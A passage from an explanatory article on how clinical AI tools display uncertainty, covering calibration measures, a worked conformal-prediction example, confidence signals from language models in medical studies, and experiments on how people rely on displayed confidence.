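| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.178 | 0.1875 |
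| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.50 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant model, like the tool that prints 85% beside every suggestion, has a perfect ECE but an AUROC no better than chance. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a test of open language models on Spain's exam for specialist training, uses both measures for this reason. ECE is more popular, but AUROC is closer to measuring whether displayed confidence can help clinicians tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

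### Building a conformal list from ten patients

Split conformal prediction, which produces the lists described in the previous section, works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. The developer takes patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not train on, and gives each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true diagnosis. Here are ten invented patients, in order of score:

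| Patient | True diagnosis | Probability the model gave it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heart attack | 96% | 0.04 |
| 2 | Heart attack | 94% | 0.06 |
| 3 | Pneumonia | 91% | 0.09 |
| 4 | Heart attack | 88% | 0.12 |
| 5 | Heart attack | 82% | 0.18 |
| 6 | Pneumonia | 74% | 0.26 |
| 7 | Heart attack | 65% | 0.35 |
| 8 | Torn aorta | 48% | 0.52 |
| 9 | Torn aorta | 15% | 0.85 |
| 10 | Torn aorta | 4% | 0.96 |

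For coverage of 1 − α with *n* patients, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 10 patients and 80% coverage, the position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.85. The tool then lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

| New patient | Heart attack | Torn aorta | Pneumonia | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
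| A | 94% | 5% | 1% | Heart attack |
| B | 55% | 38% | 7% | Heart attack, torn aorta |
| C | 45% | 30% | 25% | All three |

If a new patient comes from the same population as the ten, his score is equally likely to fall in any of 11 positions among theirs. It is no higher than the ninth score in 9 of those positions, so the guaranteed coverage is 82%. A poor model has the same guaranteed coverage but produces longer lists.

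Ten patients are too few in practice. For 95% coverage, the position would be 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, which rounds up to 11. There are only ten scores, so the tool would have to list every diagnosis for every patient. The 82% is also an average over the sets of ten patients the developer might have drawn. About 15% of such sets would give a threshold that covers fewer than 70% of future patients.

### Why the guarantee doesn't hold for every group

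With a threshold of 0.85, the list includes the correct diagnosis for all seven patients without a tear but only two of the three with one. Patient A's list contains only "heart attack". If he has a torn aorta, that list is wrong, even though a one-item list should indicate low uncertainty.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) found that when an image classifier's top answer was wrong, the list of possible answers was less likely to include the right one as the model's confidence rose. This held even after temperature scaling.

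Without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee exact coverage for each individual patient and still keep its lists short enough to be useful. Such a guarantee would require many earlier patients identical to the new one. Developers can instead set a separate threshold for each group of patients, if they have enough data. With only three tears among the ten patients, the tool can guarantee 80% coverage for tears only by putting "torn aorta" on every list. For 95% coverage, a group needs at least 19 patients before the tool can leave anything off.

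Kaur and colleagues propose adjusting the threshold using the model's confidence and a "trust score". The trust score compares how close a case is to training cases with the predicted diagnosis and to training cases with any other diagnosis. The adjustment improved coverage across skin types in a set of clinical photographs, without needing skin type labels.

The "true" diagnosis in the calibration data can also be doubtful. For many skin conditions it is a majority vote among dermatologists, which hides their disagreement. In *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023) calibrated lists of possible diagnoses to these votes, aiming for 72% coverage. Coverage of the dermatologists' opinions fell short of that target by 10% on average. The researchers closed the gap by calibrating to labels drawn at random in proportion to those opinions. A hospital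 that calibrates to majority votes will get lists that are too short for patients whose diagnosis is ambiguous.

### Other hospitals and other patients

In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) built lists meant to include the correct label 80% of the time. They used two collections of skin images, one mostly of white patients and the other of Asian patients. Their classifiers were right about 70% of the time, and the lists matched the 80% target in both collections. But they calibrated the lists separately on patients from each collection, so the study doesn't test whether lists calibrated elsewhere would match their target at a new hospital.

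In one of Bhattacharyya and colleagues' worked examples, the top diagnosis was wrong at 44%, but the right one was second at 43%, so a doctor would have seen both. In another, the list had three entries and still missed the right answer, dermatofibroma, a benign growth that was the rarest of the eight conditions, with 239 of about 23,000 images. They report list length and top-two accuracy by age and sex, but neither measure shows whether coverage reached 80% in each group.

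A change in the mix of patients alone can break the guarantee. Suppose a tool's lists include the true diagnosis for 95% of patients with a heart attack and 50% of those with a tear. If one patient in ten has a tear and the rest have heart attacks, coverage is 90.5%. At a specialist heart centre where four in ten have a tear, coverage falls to 77% with the same model and threshold. A new scanner can also break the guarantee by changing the images.

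Accuracy also often falls when a model is used on data unlike its training data. The review *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer* (Wei, Tada and colleagues, 2024) describes a melanoma model that was trained on lighter skin and did worse on darker skin. It adds that tests on a developer's own data often overestimate performance elsewhere. Surgical ink marks and scale bars in a photograph can also affect predictions. An uncertainty display should show lower confidence when accuracy falls. If accuracy drops from 90% to 75% and the screen still shows 90%, doctors get no warning just when they need to check more. The review does cite one encouraging result, in which conformal prediction improved the diagnosis of prostate biopsies by flagging unreliable predictions.

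Language models are also less well calibrated on unfamiliar data. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports non-medical tests that averaged confidence over repeated answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 17.6 points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced these to 9.7 and 18.2, so the error on unfamiliar questions was still nearly twice as large.

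### Three signals from a language model

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It has no fixed list of diagnoses to which softmax could assign probabilities, so researchers use three substitutes. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a number. They can read the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer. Or they can ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives standard formulas for the last two:

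Token confidence = exp((1/*m*) Σ ln *ℓ*ᵢ), where *ℓ*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th of *m* tokens

Agreement = number of times the most common answer appears / number of answers

Token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers can both be misleading in medicine. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, describe a wrong diagnosis of "anticholinergic toxicity", which the model generated as five tokens. It gave the first token, "Ant", a low probability, but the others were almost certain to follow, so the average was 0.754. Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, and long medical terms are very predictable after the first syllable. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) make this point in the subtitle of their paper on diagnosis generation, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". Agreement is misleading when a model repeats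 the same mistake. A patient whose only symptom is fever might have flu, a cold or pneumonia, but a model may answer "flu" every time if flu was the most common of these in its training data.

A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to display, but it can be almost constant. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which small models gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Training on human ratings, which most chatbots undergo, makes token probabilities less accurate, according to *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of medical image questions.

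Ren and colleagues compared 27 versions of these signals on 583 cases from three medical datasets. They revealed each case in stages, from a single sentence to the full history, and asked for an open-ended diagnosis at each stage. They tested the open model Llama-3.1 and the closed model GPT-4.1. Only 11 of the 27 versions work on a closed model, because the others need its internal probabilities. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model may face the same restriction.

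No signal was best on every set of cases. With Llama-3.1, the entropy of the token probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) had an AUROC of 0.766 on licensing-exam cases but 0.501, no better than chance, on simulated consultations. Stated confidence was best at separating right from wrong answers on the two sets of consultations but did poorly on the exam cases, where agreement was best. As the models received more of the patient's history, their average stated confidence rose steadily with their average accuracy, with correlations of 0.87 or higher across six levels of information. Because these correlations compare averages, they are much weaker evidence that stated confidence can identify which individual diagnoses are wrong.

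Studies outside medicine are just as divided. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness, though only at 0.31, but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the ranking of signals can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers are identical. A developer would therefore have to test each signal on the intended task and patients.

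### Stated confidence on medical questions

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial models the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
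| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, so a hospital cannot infer one from the other. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Part of any ECE is noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model that is right about 89% of the time would have an ECE of nearly 0.03 on 100 questions.

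ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence. An ECE of 0.10 therefore doesn't have to mean confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten, although Boie and colleagues suggest it does. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano was right on 93.5% of 108 cases with a definite answer but stated 78.4% confidence on average. Its ECE was 0.151, worse than any model in the table, yet it was wrong on only 6.5% of the cases. That ECE equals the gap between its accuracy and its average confidence, which can happen only if the model was underconfident in every bin.

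The model's Brier score of 0.077 was also worse than the 0.061 it would have got by stating 93.5% confidence every time. But its AUROC was 0.876, so its wrong answers usually came with lower confidence than its correct ones. The AUROC is only a rough estimate because it depends on about seven wrong answers. A doctor could use that difference in confidence, and a developer could correct the model's underconfidence with a method like temperature scaling.

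In other tests, models' uncertainty estimates were almost no help in identifying errors. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* examined explanations, written for patients, of scan reports and found a correlation of at most 0.124 between stated confidence and accuracy. Models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of the errors graded "Score 1", with rates from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. Agreement was no better a guide to accuracy in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. On its clinical problems, o1, Gemini-pro, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were often wrong but consistent, and so appeared overconfident.

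The contrast may come from the type of task as much as from the models. Exam questions contain the information needed to answer them and have one correct option. They may also have been in the training data, so calibration on old public questions is probably a best case. The Spanish exam study controls for possible training exposure by separately scoring the 2025 exam, which candidates sat after all four models were released.

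### Final diagnoses and differentials

A differential, the list of possible diagnoses, is useful only if the right ones are on it. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written cases, three times each. The models received each case in stages and answered questions about the differential, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. According to Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information, but they failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

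The 80% figure makes the models look worse than they probably are. A model got full credit for a question only if it chose every correct option and no others. If a question had eight options and a model judged each correctly 82% of the time, it would get the whole question right only about 20% of the time. In the study's regression analysis, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower for differentials than for final diagnoses, which is still a clear weakness but a much smaller one than the 80% figure suggests.

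Rao and colleagues conclude that language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers". This is an interpretation of the models' low scores, since the study did not measure their confidence and a model could also fail by listing too many diagnoses. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) asked models for probabilities across a differential, in cases with images. Several models gave substantial probability to diagnoses that physicians considered unacceptable. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, while several open and medically specialised models did poorly even when a plausible diagnosis was on their list. Medical training alone evidently does not ensure a sensible spread of probabilities.

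### Recognising when the evidence is too thin

A diagnosis can be correct but premature. Ren and colleagues give the example of a patient with stomach pain and fever, for whom "food poisoning" may turn out to be correct even though appendicitis would fit the same facts. Their method, MedConf, retrieves the expected symptoms of the proposed diagnosis and marks each as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has reported, and the model bases its confidence on these marks. With Llama-3.1 on simulated consultations, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods, though the average is easier to beat than the best of them.

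ConfiDx learned from examples to recognise such cases. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) took about 17,000 hospital notes from Boston, marked the evidence that met official diagnostic criteria, and deleted some of that evidence from half the notes. They then trained four open models, each with 70 billion parameters, to give a diagnosis, explain it and indicate whether the evidence was sufficient.

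The models recognised at most 5.7% of the notes with missing evidence before this training, and 59% to 66% after it. The headline measure excludes false alarms, so the last column estimates them from the F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms.

| Test notes | Incomplete notes recognised | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, same diseases | 59% to 66% | 20% to 25% |
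| Another health system, in Minnesota | 50% | 25% |
| Same hospital, diseases not in training | 47% | 42% |

On new diseases, the models flagged incomplete notes only slightly more often than complete ones, so a doctor could learn very little from a flag. Zhou and colleagues describe this result as fairly robust, but the false alarms suggest it is not. Performance fell less when the models were moved to another health system. The gaps in the notes were also made artificially, by deletion, and gaps in real notes may be harder to spot.

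In a further test, specialists diagnosed 200 of the notes about unfamiliar diseases and gave their answers to ConfiDx, which then produced its own. The specialists were wrong in 10 of the 158 cases where the model agreed with them and in 28 of the 42 where it disagreed. Disagreement was therefore a strong sign that the specialist was wrong, yet seeing the model's output did not substantially improve the specialists' diagnoses. It did improve their recognition of uncertain cases by 10.7%.

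Zhou and colleagues also compared ConfiDx with larger models on published case reports, giving each model the correct diagnosis and its criteria. On 20 of these reports, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 were right 45% to 65% of the time about whether the evidence was sufficient, compared with 80% to 90% for the ConfiDx models. With so few reports, each one accounts for five percentage points of a model's score.

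### How the tested models compare with current ones

GPT-4o, o1 and Llama-3.1 date from 2024, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the best models in the *JAMA Network Open* study date from 2025. That study also left optional reasoning modes off. The models' developers have since released several stronger generations, so the error rates above probably overstate how often current models are wrong. It is less clear whether their confidence estimates have improved as much as their accuracy, partly because training can reward guessing.

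*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test, found that larger models tend to be better calibrated than smaller ones in the same generation, but that newer models are not always better calibrated than older ones. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 on logic proofs. At GPT-5.2's highest confidence level the error was only 0.008, so its accuracy there closely matched its stated confidence. Clinical displays need this kind of calibration, but it may not carry over from logic to patients.

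The most recent medical evidence comes from *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tested models from the summer of 2026 on questions about health records. It scores them separately on questions whose correct answer is "yes", "no", "lack" or "amb". The last two appear to mean that the record lacks the necessary information or is ambiguous.

| Model | Yes | No | Lack | Amb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.762 | 0.716 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
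| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.772 | 0.633 | 0.649 | 0.609 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.738 | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.526 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.738 | 0.636 | 0.353 | 0.500 |

The strongest models now recognise missing information almost as well as they answer ordinary questions. Kimi, an open model, matches Gemini when the answer is "yes" but gets less than half Gemini's score when the record lacks the answer. A hospital that compared the two only on questions with a clear answer would miss this difference.

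## Experiments with people who are not clinicians

A percentage or a list of diagnoses helps the man with chest pain only if his doctor reads it, understands it and acts on it. Most tests of how people use such information recruit volunteers from online platforms. Researchers can enlist hundreds of them in days, assign displays at random and decide in advance how confident the AI will look when it is wrong. No hospital would allow that last step with real patients. But the volunteers usually have no expertise in the task, and a mistake costs them a few cents of bonus pay. In most of the tasks, volunteers who doubt the AI also can't gather more information, as a doctor could by ordering a scan, so they can only guess.

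### Confidence that changes from case to case

In one of the earliest experiments, reported in 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly landing approaches in a simulator while ice formed on the aircraft. A decision aid helped them detect the ice and respond to it. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change with the conditions. The second group had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. However, the pilots could feel within seconds whether the advice had helped, while a doctor who gives blood thinners to a patient with a torn aorta may discover the mistake too late.

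In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested confidence scores on 72 online workers. The workers used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They practised on 20 people and then judged 40 more, first alone and then with help from an AI. They earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Half of them also saw the AI's confidence score, given as the number of times out of ten it was right about similar people.

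When participants saw the confidence scores, they adopted the AI's answer much more often if its confidence was above 80%, whereas without the scores they adopted it about equally often whatever its confidence. The scores had the same effect when participants had to decide whether to hand the question over to the AI without seeing its answer. So participants used the scores sensibly, but their final answers were no more accurate than without them.

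Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for people and the AI. Participants were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. When a low confidence score led participants to keep their own answers, those answers were on average no better than the AI answers they rejected.

The task also left little room for a display of uncertainty to improve decisions. With two possible answers, the AI's confidence in its preferred one can't fall below 50%, so a participant with no knowledge of her own should follow it every time, whether the score is 5 out of 10 or 9 out of 10. The doctor with the chest-pain patient, by contrast, can order a scan when the AI is only 55% confident. The null result is therefore weak evidence about clinicians who can gather more information, though it does apply to those who can't. The study also had only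 nine people in each of its eight groups.

### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends that clinical tools show how well the AI did on earlier cases like the current one. The recommendation is based on an experiment with 272 people, in which stating the AI's accuracy on similar cases improved decisions but stating its overall accuracy did not.

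The underlying study appears to be Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, which has the same number of participants and several of the same researchers. In a non-medical task, online volunteers judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They learned after each decision whether they had been right.

The table gives each group's average score and its odds of following the AI, relative to people who saw only the AI's answer. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

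| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following, AI right | Odds of following, AI wrong with high confidence | Odds of following, AI wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.32 | 1.31 (not significant) | 1.38 (not significant) |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.06 | 2.79 | 0.61 |
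| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.23 | 1.88 | 0.55 |

People shown the AI's confidence score benefited at least as much as people shown its accuracy on similar cases, a result missing from the abstract of the medical article. Both groups did significantly better than people with no AI. The overall accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it couldn't show which cases the AI was more likely to get right.

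The most worrying errors for a clinician are those the tool makes with high confidence, such as showing "heart attack, 94%" for a patient with a torn aorta. Participants were more likely to follow confident but wrong advice when they saw either the confidence score or the AI's accuracy on similar cases than when they saw no measure of confidence. In the original data, showing accuracy on similar cases did less harm for these errors than showing the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant. Gurney and colleagues nevertheless describe showing accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident.

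The two displays reduced over-reliance when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, and they reduced under-reliance when it was right. The net benefit therefore depends on what share of a tool's errors come with low confidence. Behzad and colleagues set that share at half by choosing four errors with high confidence and four with low. If nearly all of a tool's errors came with high confidence, displaying the confidence could leave users worse off.

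The experiment also can't show which display better identifies errors, because the researchers chose cases in which both figures were above 80% or both were below it. It therefore mainly compares two ways of presenting similar information.

### Lists of possible answers

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran the main experiment on lists of possible answers, a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming everyday objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, or classifying names in Wikipedia sentences, for instance as an athlete or a company.

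For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set, a list whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list on calibration data and told participants how often the list contained the right answer. They did not show probabilities or put the most likely answer first. Participants could choose an answer that wasn't on the list, and saw the correct one after each response.

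| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the model's top answer | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
| Coverage of three-answer lists | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Coverage of conformal lists | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average length of conformal lists | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Effect of three-answer lists compared with no help | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
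| Effect of conformal lists compared with no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Effect of conformal lists compared with three-answer lists | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The effect sizes are differences in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation between participants. In the emotion task, an effect size of 0.4 is a rise in accuracy from 55.4% to 59.1%. People were more accurate with conformal lists than with three-answer lists in all three tasks, even though the conformal lists contained the right answer slightly less often on the test cases. Conformal lists made people significantly faster only in the task with names.

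This is good evidence that lists of varying length are more useful than lists of fixed length, but weaker evidence that they keep people sceptical. The gain was largest when the conformal list had a single entry, which effectively gave participants the model's answer. Participants with a fixed three-answer list still had to choose among three unranked options, even when the model was almost certain of one. Much of the benefit could therefore come from helping people accept right answers on easy cases, with little change in how carefully they checked hard ones.

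The trial didn't include a group that saw only the model's top answer, though one would have helped to settle this. Most clinical tools already display a top answer, so a hospital would want to know whether adding a list improves on that. For emotions and names, the model's top answer was more accurate than people who saw either kind of list.

Cresswell and colleagues also recorded how often people chose an answer from the list. With conformal lists, they did so 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. With three-answer lists, the shares were two points higher for objects and emotions. This could mean that conformal lists helped people judge how far to rely on them, but the averages would look the same if people rejected lists that held the right answer and accepted lists that didn't.

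Two follow-up tests with another 150 people varied the quality of the lists. When the researchers lengthened the conformal lists for emotions from 2.49 to 2.77 entries on average, accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer lists had a single entry. Using a weaker model to recognise objects, one that was right 61.1% of the time, removed much of the advantage of conformal lists. In the main trial, the model was poor at recognising certain objects, such as bandages and buckets, and people with conformal lists tended to do worse on those than people without help. The same could happen in medicine if a tool is poor at recognising a rare condition that a doctor would otherwise have caught.

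### Doubt in words

Language models can express doubt in words as well as numbers. Sunnie Kim and colleagues' 2024 paper *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with a first-person phrase such as the one in the paper's title, participants agreed with them less often and were more accurate. An exploratory analysis attributed the gain to less over-reliance on wrong answers, although some over-reliance remained. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

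This experiment was the closest of these to the clinic in subject because its questions were medical, but its participants were more like patients looking up symptoms than like doctors. Like BODHI's questions, phrases that express uncertainty can help users find mistakes only if they don't appear in nearly every answer.

Later work has been less encouraging about showing doubt beside an answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check facts in sentences from Google's Gemini model, with help from an AI that searched the web. They focused on 280 sentences for which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on about 60.5% of these, so its low confidence was accurate, while unaided workers were right on about 69%. Separate groups of workers saw different parts of the AI's output. Its confidence was shown as a word and a number,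 such as "low (65%)".

Workers who saw the AI's verdict and confidence did significantly worse than unaided workers on sentences the AI got wrong. They followed the AI too often despite an accurate warning that it was unsure. Among workers who saw the AI's full output, including its reasoning, those also shown its confidence were right on 84% of the sentences the AI got right, compared with 86% for those not shown it. Both of these groups over-relied on the AI when it was wrong.

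Only one display improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. It showed the search results and quotations from web pages, but no verdict, reasoning or confidence. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for unaided workers, but the difference was not significant. In the chest-pain case, the equivalent would be to show the doctor the abnormal parts of the heart tracing, or the note that the pain runs through to the patient's back, and let the doctor make the diagnosis.

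With practice, the workers' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round of the study to 82.7% in the last. By the last round, the evidence display no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with confidence significantly lowered accuracy compared with no help. If expertise has the same effect as practice, clinicians may gain less from such displays than novices, and could lose more.

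In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared probabilities with written explanations. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, answered ten logic questions from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 got six right and four wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
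|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

When the AI showed probabilities, the average participant corrected 0.3 more of its wrong answers over ten questions, but also rejected 0.45 more of its right ones. The groups were too small for differences of this size to be strong evidence. Even so, counting only the corrected errors would have made the probabilities look like a success.

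People who read the model's explanations did far better, and were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. On visual puzzles, the pattern was reversed. A hundred people solved these either alone or with one of four kinds of AI help, again with the AI right 60% of the time. Those given explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, and those given probabilities corrected 37.5%. However, the differences between the kinds of help just missed statistical significance, and the explanations and probabilities came from different models. In a test with 27 people, explanations of the AI's answers to such puzzles made them more confident but no more accurate.

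One plausible reason for the contrast is that readers can check an explanation of a logic question line by line against the text. Visual patterns are harder to describe in words, and the descriptions are harder to check. If so, written explanations may be more useful for case summaries than for scans.

### People's confidence drifts towards the AI's

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that users' confidence in their own judgement is linked to the confidence the AI displays, although these experiments treat the two as separate. In the study, 270 people each made 120 income predictions and stated their confidence in each one. They made the first 40 alone, the next 40 alongside an AI and the last 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was 80.4%.

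Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and was still closer than at the start once the AI was removed. Their accuracy did not change and averaged about 64%. It made no detectable difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them as an equal or made the decision while they watched. Telling people after each prediction whether they had been right reduced this shift, and their confidence in the last stage was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

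For most people, drifting towards the AI's confidence made calibration worse. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it made them more overconfident. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 with the AI and 0.03 afterwards, neither of which differs significantly from zero.

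Every participant worked with the AI, so the study can't rule out that confidence would have risen with practice anyway. Li and colleagues reply that some people who began more confident than the AI became less so. This is some evidence that practice wasn't the only cause, but people with extreme scores on one measurement tend to score closer to the average on the next.

Extra self-confidence does not necessarily lead to automation bias. Among the 90 people the AI advised, those with worse calibration followed its wrong advice less often but also rejected its correct advice more often, and their final decisions were less accurate. A tool that usually shows high confidence could therefore make a doctor surer of herself and less willing to accept advice that contradicts her judgement. Such a tool would also complicate human-aligned calibration, which uses the doctor's confidence as an input,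 because that confidence may already reflect what the tool showed her in earlier cases.

The same drift can be useful if the AI looks less sure than its users. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preprint from November 2026, tested this with 300 novices, who judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can indicate cancer. They saw the correct answer after each of the first 100 cells, the AI's prediction after each of the next 100, and neither for the last 180. The AI was right for about 94% of cells, and the participants knew this.

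One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for a model this accurate because it was trained on human probability judgements. A second group saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and therefore close to 0% or 100% for most cells. A control group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Novices in all three groups began far too sure of themselves. According to the study's fitted curves, when they were 95% sure of an answer, they were right only about 70% of the time. By the final stage, novices who saw the cautious probabilities were right about 83% of the time at that level of confidence. Their calibration error, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The other two groups did not improve on this measure.

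But the people who saw cautious probabilities had not learned which cells were difficult. Accuracy rose by about three points in every group, from roughly 70%, and the cautious group gained no clear advantage in resolution. The researchers also corrected each person's judgements for general overconfidence and compared how informative they were in Blackwell's sense. Informativeness had risen only slightly, and the rise looked the same in all three groups. People had become less certain about everything, which is also the effect of temperature scaling on an overconfident model.

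A change like this would lead the emergency doctor to order more scans across all her patients with chest pain, with no better idea of which ones need them. That might still be an improvement if she had been overconfident, but an experienced doctor who is usually right could become underconfident. The test took place within about an hour of the AI exposure, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

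### Deliberately overstated confidence

Overstating a probability can improve people's decisions, just as understating one can improve their calibration. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, first measured how people use advice. Volunteers dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm or predicted incomes, choosing between two answers and marking their confidence on a scale. They then saw advice, which was the average of earlier volunteers' answers, used as a stand-in for an AI, and was roughly calibrated. They could move their marker in response, but about half the time they did not.

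The researchers trained a small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to advice, and another to predict by how much. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would make people's final answers best, without changing which answer the advice favoured. If *p* is the true confidence in the recommended answer, the display shows:

Displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*αA* + *β*))), where *A* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

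With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the display shows *p* itself. Raising *β* increases every displayed figure, especially the low ones. With the same *α* and *β* = 1, for example, 55% becomes 77%, 80% becomes 92% and 94% becomes 98%. The best settings had a large *β*, so the display showed fairly high confidence for even the least certain advice.

In nearly all of the four tasks in new experiments, people who saw exaggerated confidence figures improved more after advice than people who saw the original figures. Among British volunteers, who did only the paintings and cities tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the exaggerated figures. The combined American and British results were statistically significant.

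The likely reason is that these volunteers gave good advice too little weight. On their own they dated 64% of paintings correctly, while the advice was right for 90%. Following it more often was therefore likely to improve their accuracy, even if they also followed more of its errors. The gains were smaller for sarcasm and income, where the advice was right 78% of the time and people were right over 70% of the time. The main problem here was that people relied on the advice too little, whereas showing uncertainty is meant to keep them from relying on it too much.

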